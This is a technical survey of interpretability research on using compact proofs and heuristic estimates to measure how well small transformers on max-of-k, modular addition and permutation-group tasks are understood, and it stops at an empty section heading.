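The task is to output the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, compared with 3,481 for addition modulo 59. The researchers could not feasibly check every input for sequences longer than four numbers.

The experiments used 151 transformers, each with one attention head, vectors of 32 numbers, no MLP layer and a different seed. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

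The logits of such a network are the sum of contributions from the attention head and from the skip connection around it, called the direct path. The head's behaviour depends on two large tables, which a computer can calculate by multiplying weight matrices. The attention table gives the attention score each number receives for each possible last number in the sequence. The copying table gives each number's effect on the logits when the head attends to it.

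All 151 networks worked in much the same way. When a number increases by 1, its attention score rises by about 1.24, whatever the last number is. The head's attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the one just below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to. On average, attending to a number raises that number's logit about 21.7 above the others. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences have a maximum that small. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect.

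For the input 12, 50, 7, 49, the head gives about 77% of its weight to 50 and almost all the rest to 49. With these average figures, the logit for 50 is about 12 higher than the logit for 49. The hardest inputs are those like 49, 50, 49, 49, where the three copies of 49 together get 47% of the weight. The logit for 50 is then only about 1.5 higher, and the direct path, whose entries have a typical size of 2.5, could make the network give the wrong answer.

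### What each piece of understanding saves

The table shows how the number of operations grows with the number of different values an input can take (v = 64), the length of the sequence (k = 4), and the length of the vectors (d = 32). The bounds are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Growth | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
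| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean-plus-difference trick | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with a low-rank attention table | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which takes about 140 trillion operations. It requires no understanding of how the network works, and its Q is trivial because C computes the accuracy directly.

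The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations. Its Q shows that it is enough to check *pure sequences*, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For example, replacing 30 with 12 turns the mixed input 50, 12, 30, 41 into the pure sequence 50, 12, 12, 41, and replacing 12 with 30 turns it into 50, 30, 30, 41. The head's contribution to the difference between a wrong answer's logit and the logit of 50 is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that if one replacement raises this difference, the other lowers it. The difference for the mixed sequence therefore always lies between those for the two pure ones, so if the network gets both of them right, it also gets the mixed one right. They call this property *convexity*.

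The convexity argument works because it accounts for how much attention each number gets. A cruder argument could use only the fact that a weighted average is never worse than its worst item, but this allows for the head giving no attention to the largest number, so the bound falls to zero.

The computer then has about 179,000 cases to check, one for each combination of the largest number, the last number, the third number and how many times the third number appears. Each case also takes little computation, because the computer multiplies the weights into tables once and looks up the entries instead of running the whole network each time. To avoid checking different orders separately, the proof assumes the least favourable effect of position. This lowers the accuracy it can guarantee only slightly, because these networks hardly use position.

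The bound is below the true accuracy partly because one failure can rule out many sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, it appears once, and the last number is 41. The other two places can then hold any numbers from 0 to 49, which gives 7,500 sequences. If the network fails on 50, 49, 49, 41, none of the 297 sequences with at least one 49 in those two places can count towards the bound, even though the network may well get 50, 49, 3, 41 right.

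The sub-cubic proof is shorter still because it treats all sufficiently small numbers alike, so the computer doesn't have to go through every combination of three numbers. If every other number is at least five below the largest, the largest gets over 99% of the attention, and it hardly matters which smaller numbers the sequence contains. The proof can then use the worst case for what the head copies from them.

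However, the proof counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. With a required gap of five, this would rule out 23% of all sequences, which could explain much of the drop from 0.953 to 0.702.

Treating small numbers alike relies on the attention table being close to rank one, meaning it is nearly a single column multiplied by a single row. The column is almost constant, so the last number barely affects the scores, and the row rises steadily with the number attended to. This pattern's singular value, which measures its strength, is about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13.

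A proof can also avoid computing the full attention table by replacing it with a low-rank approximation and bounding the error. This saves no operations in a network of this size, because the computer has to verify the approximation and still has to compute the full copying table, which Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound. They suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 numbers through vectors with only 32 entries.

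The *mean-plus-difference* trick tightens the bound without changing the number of operations much. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but there is only enough compute to go through two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately is possible, but the two minima may occur at different values of y. For example, let f be 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, and let g be within 1 of 10 when y = 1 and within 1 of 0 when y = 2, depending on z. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minima can give a bound as low as −1.

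The trick is to move the average of g for each y into the first term:

min(f + g) ≥ min(f + average of g) + min(g − average of g).

In the example, the first term on the right is now 10 for both values of y and the second is −1, so the bound is 9. To use this trick well, a researcher has to know which parts of the network depend strongly on which numbers. Without it, the proved accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

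The same proofs also work for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The cubic proof established average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, more than any computer could carry out.

### Proofs as worst-case ablations

Each of these shortcuts replaces part of the network's activity with something simpler, as an ablation does. But a proof has to use the most damaging value that its assumptions allow. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. Li and Janson do the opposite, using constants optimised to do as little damage as possible.

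The direct path is a simple example. Its effect depends on the last number in the sequence, so an exact calculation would combine each of the 64 possible last numbers with each of the 64 possible largest numbers. The sub-cubic proof instead finds the most that the direct path could raise each wrong answer's score, over all possible last numbers, and adds that to the contribution of each largest number. This takes 64 sums instead of 4,096. But the largest increases for two wrong answers can come from different last numbers, so the proof may allow for a combination that no real input produces.

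A proof is a much stricter test than the ablations used for circuits. Removing the effect of position on attention only changed the networks' average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, which is good evidence that position doesn't matter for typical inputs. A proof also has to rule out large effects of position on some inputs that happen to cancel on average. In return, the guarantee can cover unusual inputs, because the proofs bound accuracy separately for different groups of sequences. Researchers can combine those bounds for any distribution of valid inputs, including one chosen by an adversary.

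### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding a proof uses. Their measure, *unexplained dimensionality*, is the number of free parameters still needed to determine the network's behaviour once the proof's structural claims are assumed. The proof has to take the values of these parameters from the network without explaining them.

The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary function that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ inputs. Specifying that function takes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers, or about a billion. The cubic proof uses the fact that the network consists of an attention head and a direct path, which leaves three tables of 64 × 64 numbers and two of 64 × 4 for the effects of position. Together they contain 12,800 numbers, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. The sub-cubic proof leaves about 2¹³ numbers to specify, and the version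 with a low-rank attention table leaves about 2¹².

Across the 102 proof strategies tested, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Part of this relationship is nearly automatic, because a computer usually needs at least one operation to use each unexplained number. The relationship isn't exact, since the low-rank version leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the ordinary sub-cubic proof but takes slightly more operations.

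Unexplained dimensionality resembles a description length that counts numbers instead of bits and leaves out the structural claims. A complicated claim can therefore remove many dimensions without its own complexity being counted. Patterns that the proof doesn't use also don't lower the measure. A person can describe the copying table fairly well by saying that the largest entries are on the diagonal, but the table still contributes 4,096 dimensions, the same as a table of random numbers.

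### Faithfulness and the tightness of the bound

If proofs measure understanding, a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound for the same computation. To test this, Gross and colleagues looked at proofs that approximate the attention table by its strongest pattern. The approximation is more faithful when that pattern is much stronger than the next one. The ratio of their strengths varies from seed to seed, with a mean of about 620 and a standard deviation of 130.

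Networks with a higher ratio had tighter bounds. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness (R² = 0.41). In experiments with longer sequences or more possible numbers, it accounted for 22% to 42%. The effect is modest. On the main experiment's fitted line, tightness is only about 0.026 higher when the ratio is one standard deviation higher.

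This correlation is weak support for using bound tightness to measure faithfulness in general. The proof has to allow for the part of the attention table that the approximation leaves out, so a smaller remainder should give a tighter bound almost by construction. The result confirms that the bounds tighten as the approximation becomes more faithful, but it covers only one claim about one table, in networks that all use nearly the same algorithm. A stronger test would compare explanations of different algorithms, with some independent evidence of how faithful each explanation is.

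Across all the strategies together, the pattern reverses, and more understanding goes with looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are also much shorter, and shortening a proof usually loses information. The brute-force proof has the tightest bound and uses no understanding. Bound tightness is therefore informative only between proofs of similar length, or as part of a curve showing the trade-off between length and tightness.

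### Noise without a known structure

The approximation of the attention table is very accurate, but computing that table means multiplying several weight matrices. A shorter proof could approximate each matrix separately without computing the full product. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the possible error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became vacuous.

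The reason is that a proof can't assume errors cancel. The attention table is a product of four matrices, and each of its entries is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Suppose each matrix has a small error, and multiplying the errors gives terms of equal size. If their signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the sum is 32,768 times the size of one term, or about 181 times the typical sum. A deeper network has more multiplications, so the gap can grow with each layer.

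In principle, a proof could show that the errors cancel in a particular network, but the obvious way to do this is to multiply out the matrices, which is the computation the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such noise doesn't accumulate, and they regard this as a key obstacle to scaling up the method.

Bounding the noise more tightly can greatly raise the proved accuracy. For the direct path, a standard bound based on singular values gave a proved accuracy of 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat one number four times, so that no attention can go to any other number. Gross and colleagues then used a bound on the largest difference within each row of the table, which is more relevant because the network's answer depends only on differences between logits.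 The proved accuracy rose to 0.633, with no change in their explanation of what the network does.

This is awkward for a measure of interpretability. Gross and colleagues argue that proofs are hard to find when the network is hard to understand. That seems right for the copying table, where they can't explain how the network does something. It is less convincing for random noise, because there may be nothing more to understand about it. Two networks could use the same algorithm to find the largest number, and the one with less noisy weights would get a tighter bound, even though a person would learn the same thing from both about how they find it.

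### Estimates that assume noise cancels

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with *heuristic estimates*, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Treating the signs of the 32,768 error terms as random would give an estimated error of about 181 units. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded their work on proofs, has been developing this approach.

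ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for these estimates, the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to average its outputs on N random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of its weights, that allows a "mechanistic" estimate at least as accurate as sampling, on average, in about the same time. The post doesn't formally define "mechanistic", but roughly, the estimate must follow from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs, sampling gives an estimate of about 1 for its average output. A mechanistic estimator that started with an estimate of zero would count those 100 outputs but still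 estimate an average of zero for the remaining inputs, unless the explanation justified a different estimate.

The potential gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one failure. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million inputs and multiply them.

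Heuristic estimates lack two features that made proofs attractive as a measure of interpretability. An estimate can be too high as well as too low, so a false explanation might raise a network's apparent accuracy instead of lowering a bound. The explanations also don't have to be readable, since only an algorithm has to use them, and ARC expects many to be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. An explanation could therefore be excellent by this standard without helping people understand the network.

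The most developed results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of an MLP without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them, up to the output. More detailed versions also track higher-order *cumulants*, which describe how the distribution of activations differs from a normal distribution.

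Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks. With 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, around one in 570,000, with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.

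Random networks are a natural place to start, because their weights have no learned structure and it is usually safe to assume that errors are unrelated. Estimates for these networks can avoid the worst-case build-up of noise. But this doesn't show whether a good explanation of a learned algorithm would lead to a better estimate, which a measure of interpretability needs.

Trained networks remain an open problem. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the method's accuracy is assured only for random weights. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder, but leave this for future work. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand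 a single non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it to improve an estimate. He says good toy examples would be a major success and continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

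## Proofs for modular addition, group operations and larger models

Gross and colleagues studied networks without an MLP layer, which made the proofs much easier to write. Modular addition networks, by contrast, do most of their computation in an MLP layer. Later researchers extended the method to MLP layers and used it to choose between competing explanations of the same networks, but their attempt to apply it to language models has not yet produced a useful guarantee.

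### Why the MLP layer resisted compression

If a network multiplies a vector by ten 128 × 128 matrices in a row, a researcher can replace them with their product, a single matrix with 16,384 entries. With a ReLU between each pair of matrices, this no longer works, and the description needs all 163,840 entries.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier explanations of modular addition stopped at this obstacle. Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the MLP layer. Zhong and colleagues checked the layer's output on every input to confirm that it doubles an angle, which amounts to a brute-force proof. Yip and colleagues wanted to check the layer in time proportional to the number of weights, without running it on all 3,481 inputs.

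They trained 151 transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59, each with a different seed and 512 MLP units, and studied one of them in detail. It used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and its weights had three regularities:

- Almost every neuron reads and writes mainly one frequency.
- Each neuron has an input phase φ, which says how far its cosine is shifted, and its output phase is almost exactly 2φ.
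- The input phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

### Neurons as rectangles

These regularities are what a network would need to compute an integral numerically. In the pizza algorithm, the MLP layer receives the average of two points on a circle. With s = w(a+b)/2, a neuron with phase φ therefore receives

cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(s+φ),

and its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc+2φ). The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron at that frequency, so it can wait until the end. If it is positive, each neuron contributes

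ReLU(cos(s+φ)) · cos(wc+2φ),

multiplied by a weight of its own.

If we plot this expression as a curve against φ, each neuron's contribution is the area of a rectangle whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase and whose width is the neuron's weight. The sum of these areas approximates the area under the curve.

The exact area takes four steps to work out.

1. Let θ = s+φ. Since 2s = w(a+b), the second factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)).
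2. This expands to cos(2θ) cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin(2θ) sin(w(a+b−c)).
3. ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, but sin(2θ) changes sign, so the sine term cancels over the whole circle.
4. ReLU(cos θ) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, and the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over that range is 2/3.

The area is therefore (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)). If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the neurons on the other half of the circle are active instead, and the area is the same. Restoring the factor gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the pizza algorithm's logit up to a constant.

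A modest number of neurons approximates the area well. When a, b and c are all 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons of equal weight give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693.

### The bound and the true error

To bound the error without trying every input, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 half is linear, so ordinary matrix multiplication can compress it, and it adds nothing to the integral. For the |x|/2 half, they use a curve whose slope is never more than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Summing these differences takes one pass through the neurons and gives a single bound for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. They also add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

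The table gives errors as a fraction of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous. The last column uses the fact that the curve repeats every half circle, so the rectangles from the two halves can be overlaid, which makes them narrower.

| Frequency | True error | Bound using the whole circle | Bound with the halves overlaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
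| 18 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Even the better bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors. The sum is too large where rectangles overlap and too small where they leave gaps, so neighbouring errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for this cancellation.

These figures also don't guarantee the network's accuracy, because they cover the numerical integration but omit the skip connections, the biases and the linear half of the ReLU. A complete guarantee would have to bound these, which the paper leaves for future work.

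The linear half of the ReLU affects which formula best fits the network's logits. With the full ReLU, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula explained 86%, even though constant attention was supposed to produce the pizza algorithm. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value half, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

They trace the difference to a weak second frequency in each neuron, usually double its main one. This adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. For the inputs 20 and 50 at k = 1, where the pizza algorithm barely works, cos(w(a−b)) is −0.999, so the extra term favours the right answer at close to its maximum strength. A network can therefore use the pizza algorithm and still have logits that look like those of the clock algorithm, which fits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' doubts about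 whether trained networks ever use the clock.

The same account fits many of the other seeds, but far from all. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those, the output phases were also close to double the input phases at every key frequency, so about half of all the networks had both properties. The 100 networks gave 358 network-frequency pairs, and the true errors were below 0.1 in 295 of them. For those 295 pairs, the median bound was 47% of the vacuous level, and 99% of the bounds were below the vacuous level. The method therefore nearly always gives a non-vacuous bound when the neurons integrate accurately, but these figures exclude the cases where they don't.

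### Two explanations of the same networks

Addition modulo 59 is an example of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group, called S₅. Combining two permutations means applying one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order can affect the result.

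Small networks can learn to combine permutations, and researchers had proposed two different explanations of how they do it. In *A toy model of universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. They did not explain how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication.

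In *Grokking group multiplication with cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues described a process of elimination instead. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, and a *coset* is the set formed by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the 24 permutations that send object 1 to position 3 form a coset. According to this explanation, each neuron has one associated coset. Its two inputs cancel if the right answer is in the coset. If they don't cancel, the neuron activates and lowers the logits of the coset's members relative to the rest. Together, the neurons can rule out every wrong answer.

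Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider these two mechanisms inconsistent with each other, and use them to show why the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs as the criterion to compare the coset explanation with a new one of their own, which adds an account of how the neurons work together.

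### The rho-set explanation

In the simplest case, the new explanation uses five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each object. Each permutation has a matrix that shuffles these vectors the way the permutation shuffles the objects. The rule that assigns a matrix to each permutation is called ρ (rho), and a set of vectors that these matrices only shuffle is called a *ρ-set*. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so this circuit needs 25 neurons.

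Suppose the inputs are x and y, and z is a candidate answer. Let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is what remains of z after undoing x and y. It is the identity exactly when z is the right answer. If the vectors have length 1, the sum over all 25 neurons simplifies, up to scale, to

logit(z) = constant − (5/4) × Σ ReLU(**a** · (g**b** − **b**)).

The sum runs over the five vectors **b**, g moves **b** to g**b**, and **a** is a fixed direction that all the neurons share. For the right answer, no vector moves, so the sum is zero. For a wrong answer, at least two vectors move. Their movements along **a** add up to zero, so if any of them moves along **a**, at least one movement is positive and lowers the logit.

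Both earlier explanations were right about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights fit the ρ-set description if and only if they fit both earlier descriptions. The new explanation also describes how a neuron's input and output weights are related, and which combinations of neurons make up a complete circuit.

The explanation also accounts for why networks learn one of the two basic four-dimensional matrix representations of S₅ much more often than the other, which Chughtai and colleagues had noticed but not explained. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one, because the rare one's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors. This is good evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on the proofs.

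### What the proofs found

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, each with one hidden layer of 128 units. To turn an explanation into a proof, they built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated its margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest. They also bounded how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. If the margin for a pair of inputs is larger than this bound, the real network must get that pair right.

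In the idealised ρ-set network, the logits depend only on g, so a single run gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs. The number of operations in the proof grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20, a much smaller speedup than the factor of 120 expected from the growth rates alone.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the real networks could differ from them by more than those margins, partly because the explanation leaves many weights undetermined. For example, it requires a neuron's inputs to cancel when the answer is in the neuron's set, but doesn't specify how large their sum must be otherwise, so the proof has to assume unfavourable values.

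The ρ-set explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, but about half the networks had bounds close to 100% and most of the rest had bounds of 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the networks departed from the explanation. In these networks, the direction **a** varied between neurons, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors, or both. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing neurons approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as in modular addition. The average bound was 91.7% for the other 55 networks, and therefore about zero for these 45.

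Wu and colleagues say they discovered the differences between the networks by trying and failing to prove bounds. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so a researcher who had checked only those descriptions would have concluded that all the networks worked in the same way.

The explanation also covers a smaller share of networks for some other groups. For S₄, the permutations of four objects, 48% of networks departed from it, and for A₅, a group of 60 permutations of five objects, 78% did.

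Ablation-style tests had not revealed the problem with the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues changed their networks in several ways and found results consistent with cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained on addition modulo 53, which can't use the coset algorithm because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are itself and the identity. The results went in the same direction. For instance, reversing the sign of one input's embedding reduced accuracy to zero in both cases, while reversing the signs of both embeddings left it almost unchanged. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them could have counted against it.

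### Using features to write the proof

Writing these proofs takes a lot of mathematical work for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe for building a proof from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The recipe bounds the error one layer at a time.

1. The crosscoder finds the active features for an input and uses them to approximate the activity at each layer.
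2. If the approximation at one layer is off by at most ε, the next layer can stretch this error by at most some factor K.
3. The next layer also adds a new error, because passing the approximate activity through the real layer doesn't give exactly the crosscoder's approximation for that layer.
4. Repeating this up to the last layer bounds the error in the network's output, and therefore its loss.

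These errors can grow quickly. If K is 10, three more layers could make an error 1,000 times larger.

Part of the new error at each layer comes from interactions between features. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to the same neuron's input. The neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but treating the features separately would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. To measure this, the paper identifies the feature with the largest contribution to each neuron and treats the others as sources of error. The dominant feature's interaction with another feature is the size of the other feature's contribution to the neuron's input, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights and a normalising constant.

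Most of the experiments use a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Adding a penalty for interactions to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the error in reconstructing the activity, and to 80% with a 20% increase. The trade-off was similar in Pythia, a family of general language models of very different sizes.

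With the penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in the model's second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty lowered the performance of the full crosscoder. The features remained about as easy to describe, since a language model's descriptions predicted with similar accuracy when the features were active.

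The interaction score also seems to find meaningful relationships between features. The paper used it to sort the features into 73 clusters. Given descriptions of some of a cluster's features, a language model picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

So far, the recipe replaces hand-written proofs only in principle. Its bounds can be non-vacuous for individual MLP layers, but they are vacuous for whole models. The paper also gives an explicit interaction score only for MLP layers, and that score depends heavily on the crosscoder. The dominant feature's share rose from 30% to 80% while the language model stayed the same, so a difference of that size between two models might come from differences in crosscoder training.

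### Reading a weak bound

A bound may be weak because the network is messy, because the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or because the person who wrote the proof missed a better argument. To measure interpretability with bounds, a researcher has to find out which cause is responsible.

When the task is small enough for brute force, comparing the bound with the true value helps show where the looseness comes from. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the true integration errors were 0.03 to 0.05, so the explanation describes that part of the network well, and most of the looseness must come from the proof. For larger tasks, random sampling could give a rough estimate of the true value, but without a guarantee.

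Another check is to improve only the mathematics, keeping the network and the explanation the same. Overlaying the two halves of the circle lowered Yip and colleagues' bound for frequency 12 from 0.86 to 0.70. Gross and colleagues improved their result far more by changing how they bounded the direct path. In either case, a ranking based on the earlier bounds would partly have measured the researchers' skill.

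Whether a proof gives a meaningful bound also depends on the quantity being bounded, even when the networks' algorithms are the same. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their accuracy proofs to bound the loss but got no meaningful bounds, even from explanations that guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy. They attributed this to using methods designed for accuracy.

Applying one proof method to networks trained from many seeds can help rule out the prover's lack of skill as the reason a proof fails. The ρ-set proof gave bounds near 100% for about half the networks on S₅, so its failure on the others probably reflects a difference between the networks. The coset proof failed on every network, so the check is uninformative there. Wu and colleagues accept that some of the coset proof's worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an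 explanation, but they don't consider a vacuous bound strong evidence against one.

Researchers can also test an explanation's claims separately. Wu and colleagues checked whether **a** was constant and whether any pairs of vectors were missing. They then replaced the weights of the 55 networks that fitted the explanation with idealised ones. The fully idealised networks had lower loss than the originals, so the discarded details weren't needed for good performance. If idealising one group of weights made performance much worse, the explanation would probably be wrong about that group.

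It is harder to tell whether a network is messy or merely unexplained. One clue is whether the part the explanation leaves out has a pattern. In the networks where **a** varied between neurons, all the directions lay in a two-dimensional plane, which would be unlikely if they were random. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues think their training may have settled on a poor solution. The networks may therefore have an algorithm that is both worse and not yet understood. A leftover part with no visible pattern might be noise of the kind Gross and colleagues encountered, but a researcher could rarely be sure that nobody would find a pattern later.

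For the language models, at least part of the problem is that the explanation is incomplete. Even with all its features, the crosscoder recovered only 13% of the performance lost by removing the MLP in the last layer, compared with more than 90% in the first. A better proof technique could tighten the bounds, but it wouldn't make the crosscoder capture more of what the MLP does.

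## Ranking networks trained on different encodings

When two networks take differently encoded inputs, their interpretability scores can differ because of the encoder, the length of the input or the analyst's familiarity with one format. For lack of experiments that measure explanations across encodings, this section relies partly on worked examples with hypothetical numbers.

### Who pays for the encoder

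*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) writes modular addition as one short formula,

z = ψ(φ(x) φ(y)).

The function φ maps a number to a point on a circle in the complex plane, and ψ maps the product of two such points back to a number. A one-hot network has to learn φ, the multiplication and ψ, but a circle encoder already applies φ.

Researchers build encoders like this. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) trains transformers to attack a form of encryption that uses modular arithmetic. The moduli are so large that giving each number its own token would require an impractically large vocabulary. The encoder instead supplies each number as a point on a circle, and a learned linear layer maps the circle to an ellipse in the network's internal space. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) puts sines and cosines directly into the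 token embeddings, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues had found the same frequencies in their modulo-113 network, so this encoder contains part of their explanation of that network.

Suppose a one-hot network and a circle-encoded network both use the pizza algorithm with the same four frequencies, and the circle network's encoder supplies all four circles. Stating how to build the circles takes 69 bits, with 19 for the frequencies and 50 for a ten-symbol formula. The rest of the explanation takes 200 bits for the one-hot network and 240 for the circle network, whose units happen to be less regular.

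This edge count covers only one of the circles and leaves out the attention layer. The one-hot network needs 118 weights to give 59 numbers two coordinates each. Both networks need 118 weights to connect two coordinates to 59 answers. Each MLP unit has two incoming and two outgoing weights, and the one-hot network uses 16 units while the circle network uses 40.

| Hypothetical score | One-hot | Circle, encoder free | Circle, encoder charged |
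|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to build the circles | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| Bits for the other steps | 200 | 240 | 240 |
| Total bits | 269 | 240 | 309 |
| Edges to build one circle | 118 | 0 | 118 |
| Edges for the other steps | 182 | 278 | 278 |
| Total edges | 300 | 278 | 396 |

Both scores rank the circle network first if the encoder isn't counted and second if it is. The encoder matters more to the edge count than to the bit count, because one formula describes the whole circle, while the edge count includes separate edges for each of the 59 points.

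The score that includes the encoder is better for ranking learned algorithms. Moving work from learned weights into readable code makes the whole system easier to understand, but, as with the encoding (a+b, a−b), it doesn't show that the network learned a simpler algorithm. Leaving the encoder out is reasonable when an engineer wants to know which parts of a system still need explaining, because a person wrote the encoder and nobody has to reverse-engineer it.

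A researcher who counts the encoder's description length also has to choose what the encoder takes as input. If the input is one of 59 names in no particular order, the binary encoder is a list that assigns each name its own pattern out of 64, which takes about 289 bits. If the input is a whole number and the description language includes division, a program of a few dozen bits is enough. Whole numbers are the more natural choice for modular addition because the task is defined on them.

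A researcher should also check that the one-hot network learned the step that the encoder supplies. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) looked for circles in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, using a probe that predicts each number's last digit as an angle. The probe was 84% accurate for a network trained on nine-digit addition but 11% for one trained on three-digit addition, where guessing would give 10%. If a one-hot network never learns a circle, a circle encoder doesn't replace any part of its algorithm.

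Networks that differ in input encoding can also differ in output format. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) describes both token inputs and circle inputs, but trains the circle version to minimise angular error rather than choose among possible answers. *Salsa Fresca* also has its networks output a point in the plane. Output format accounted for most of the effect in the three-digit addition experiments described earlier, so a comparison of input encodings should keep the output format and loss the same.

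### Why raw proof costs do not transfer

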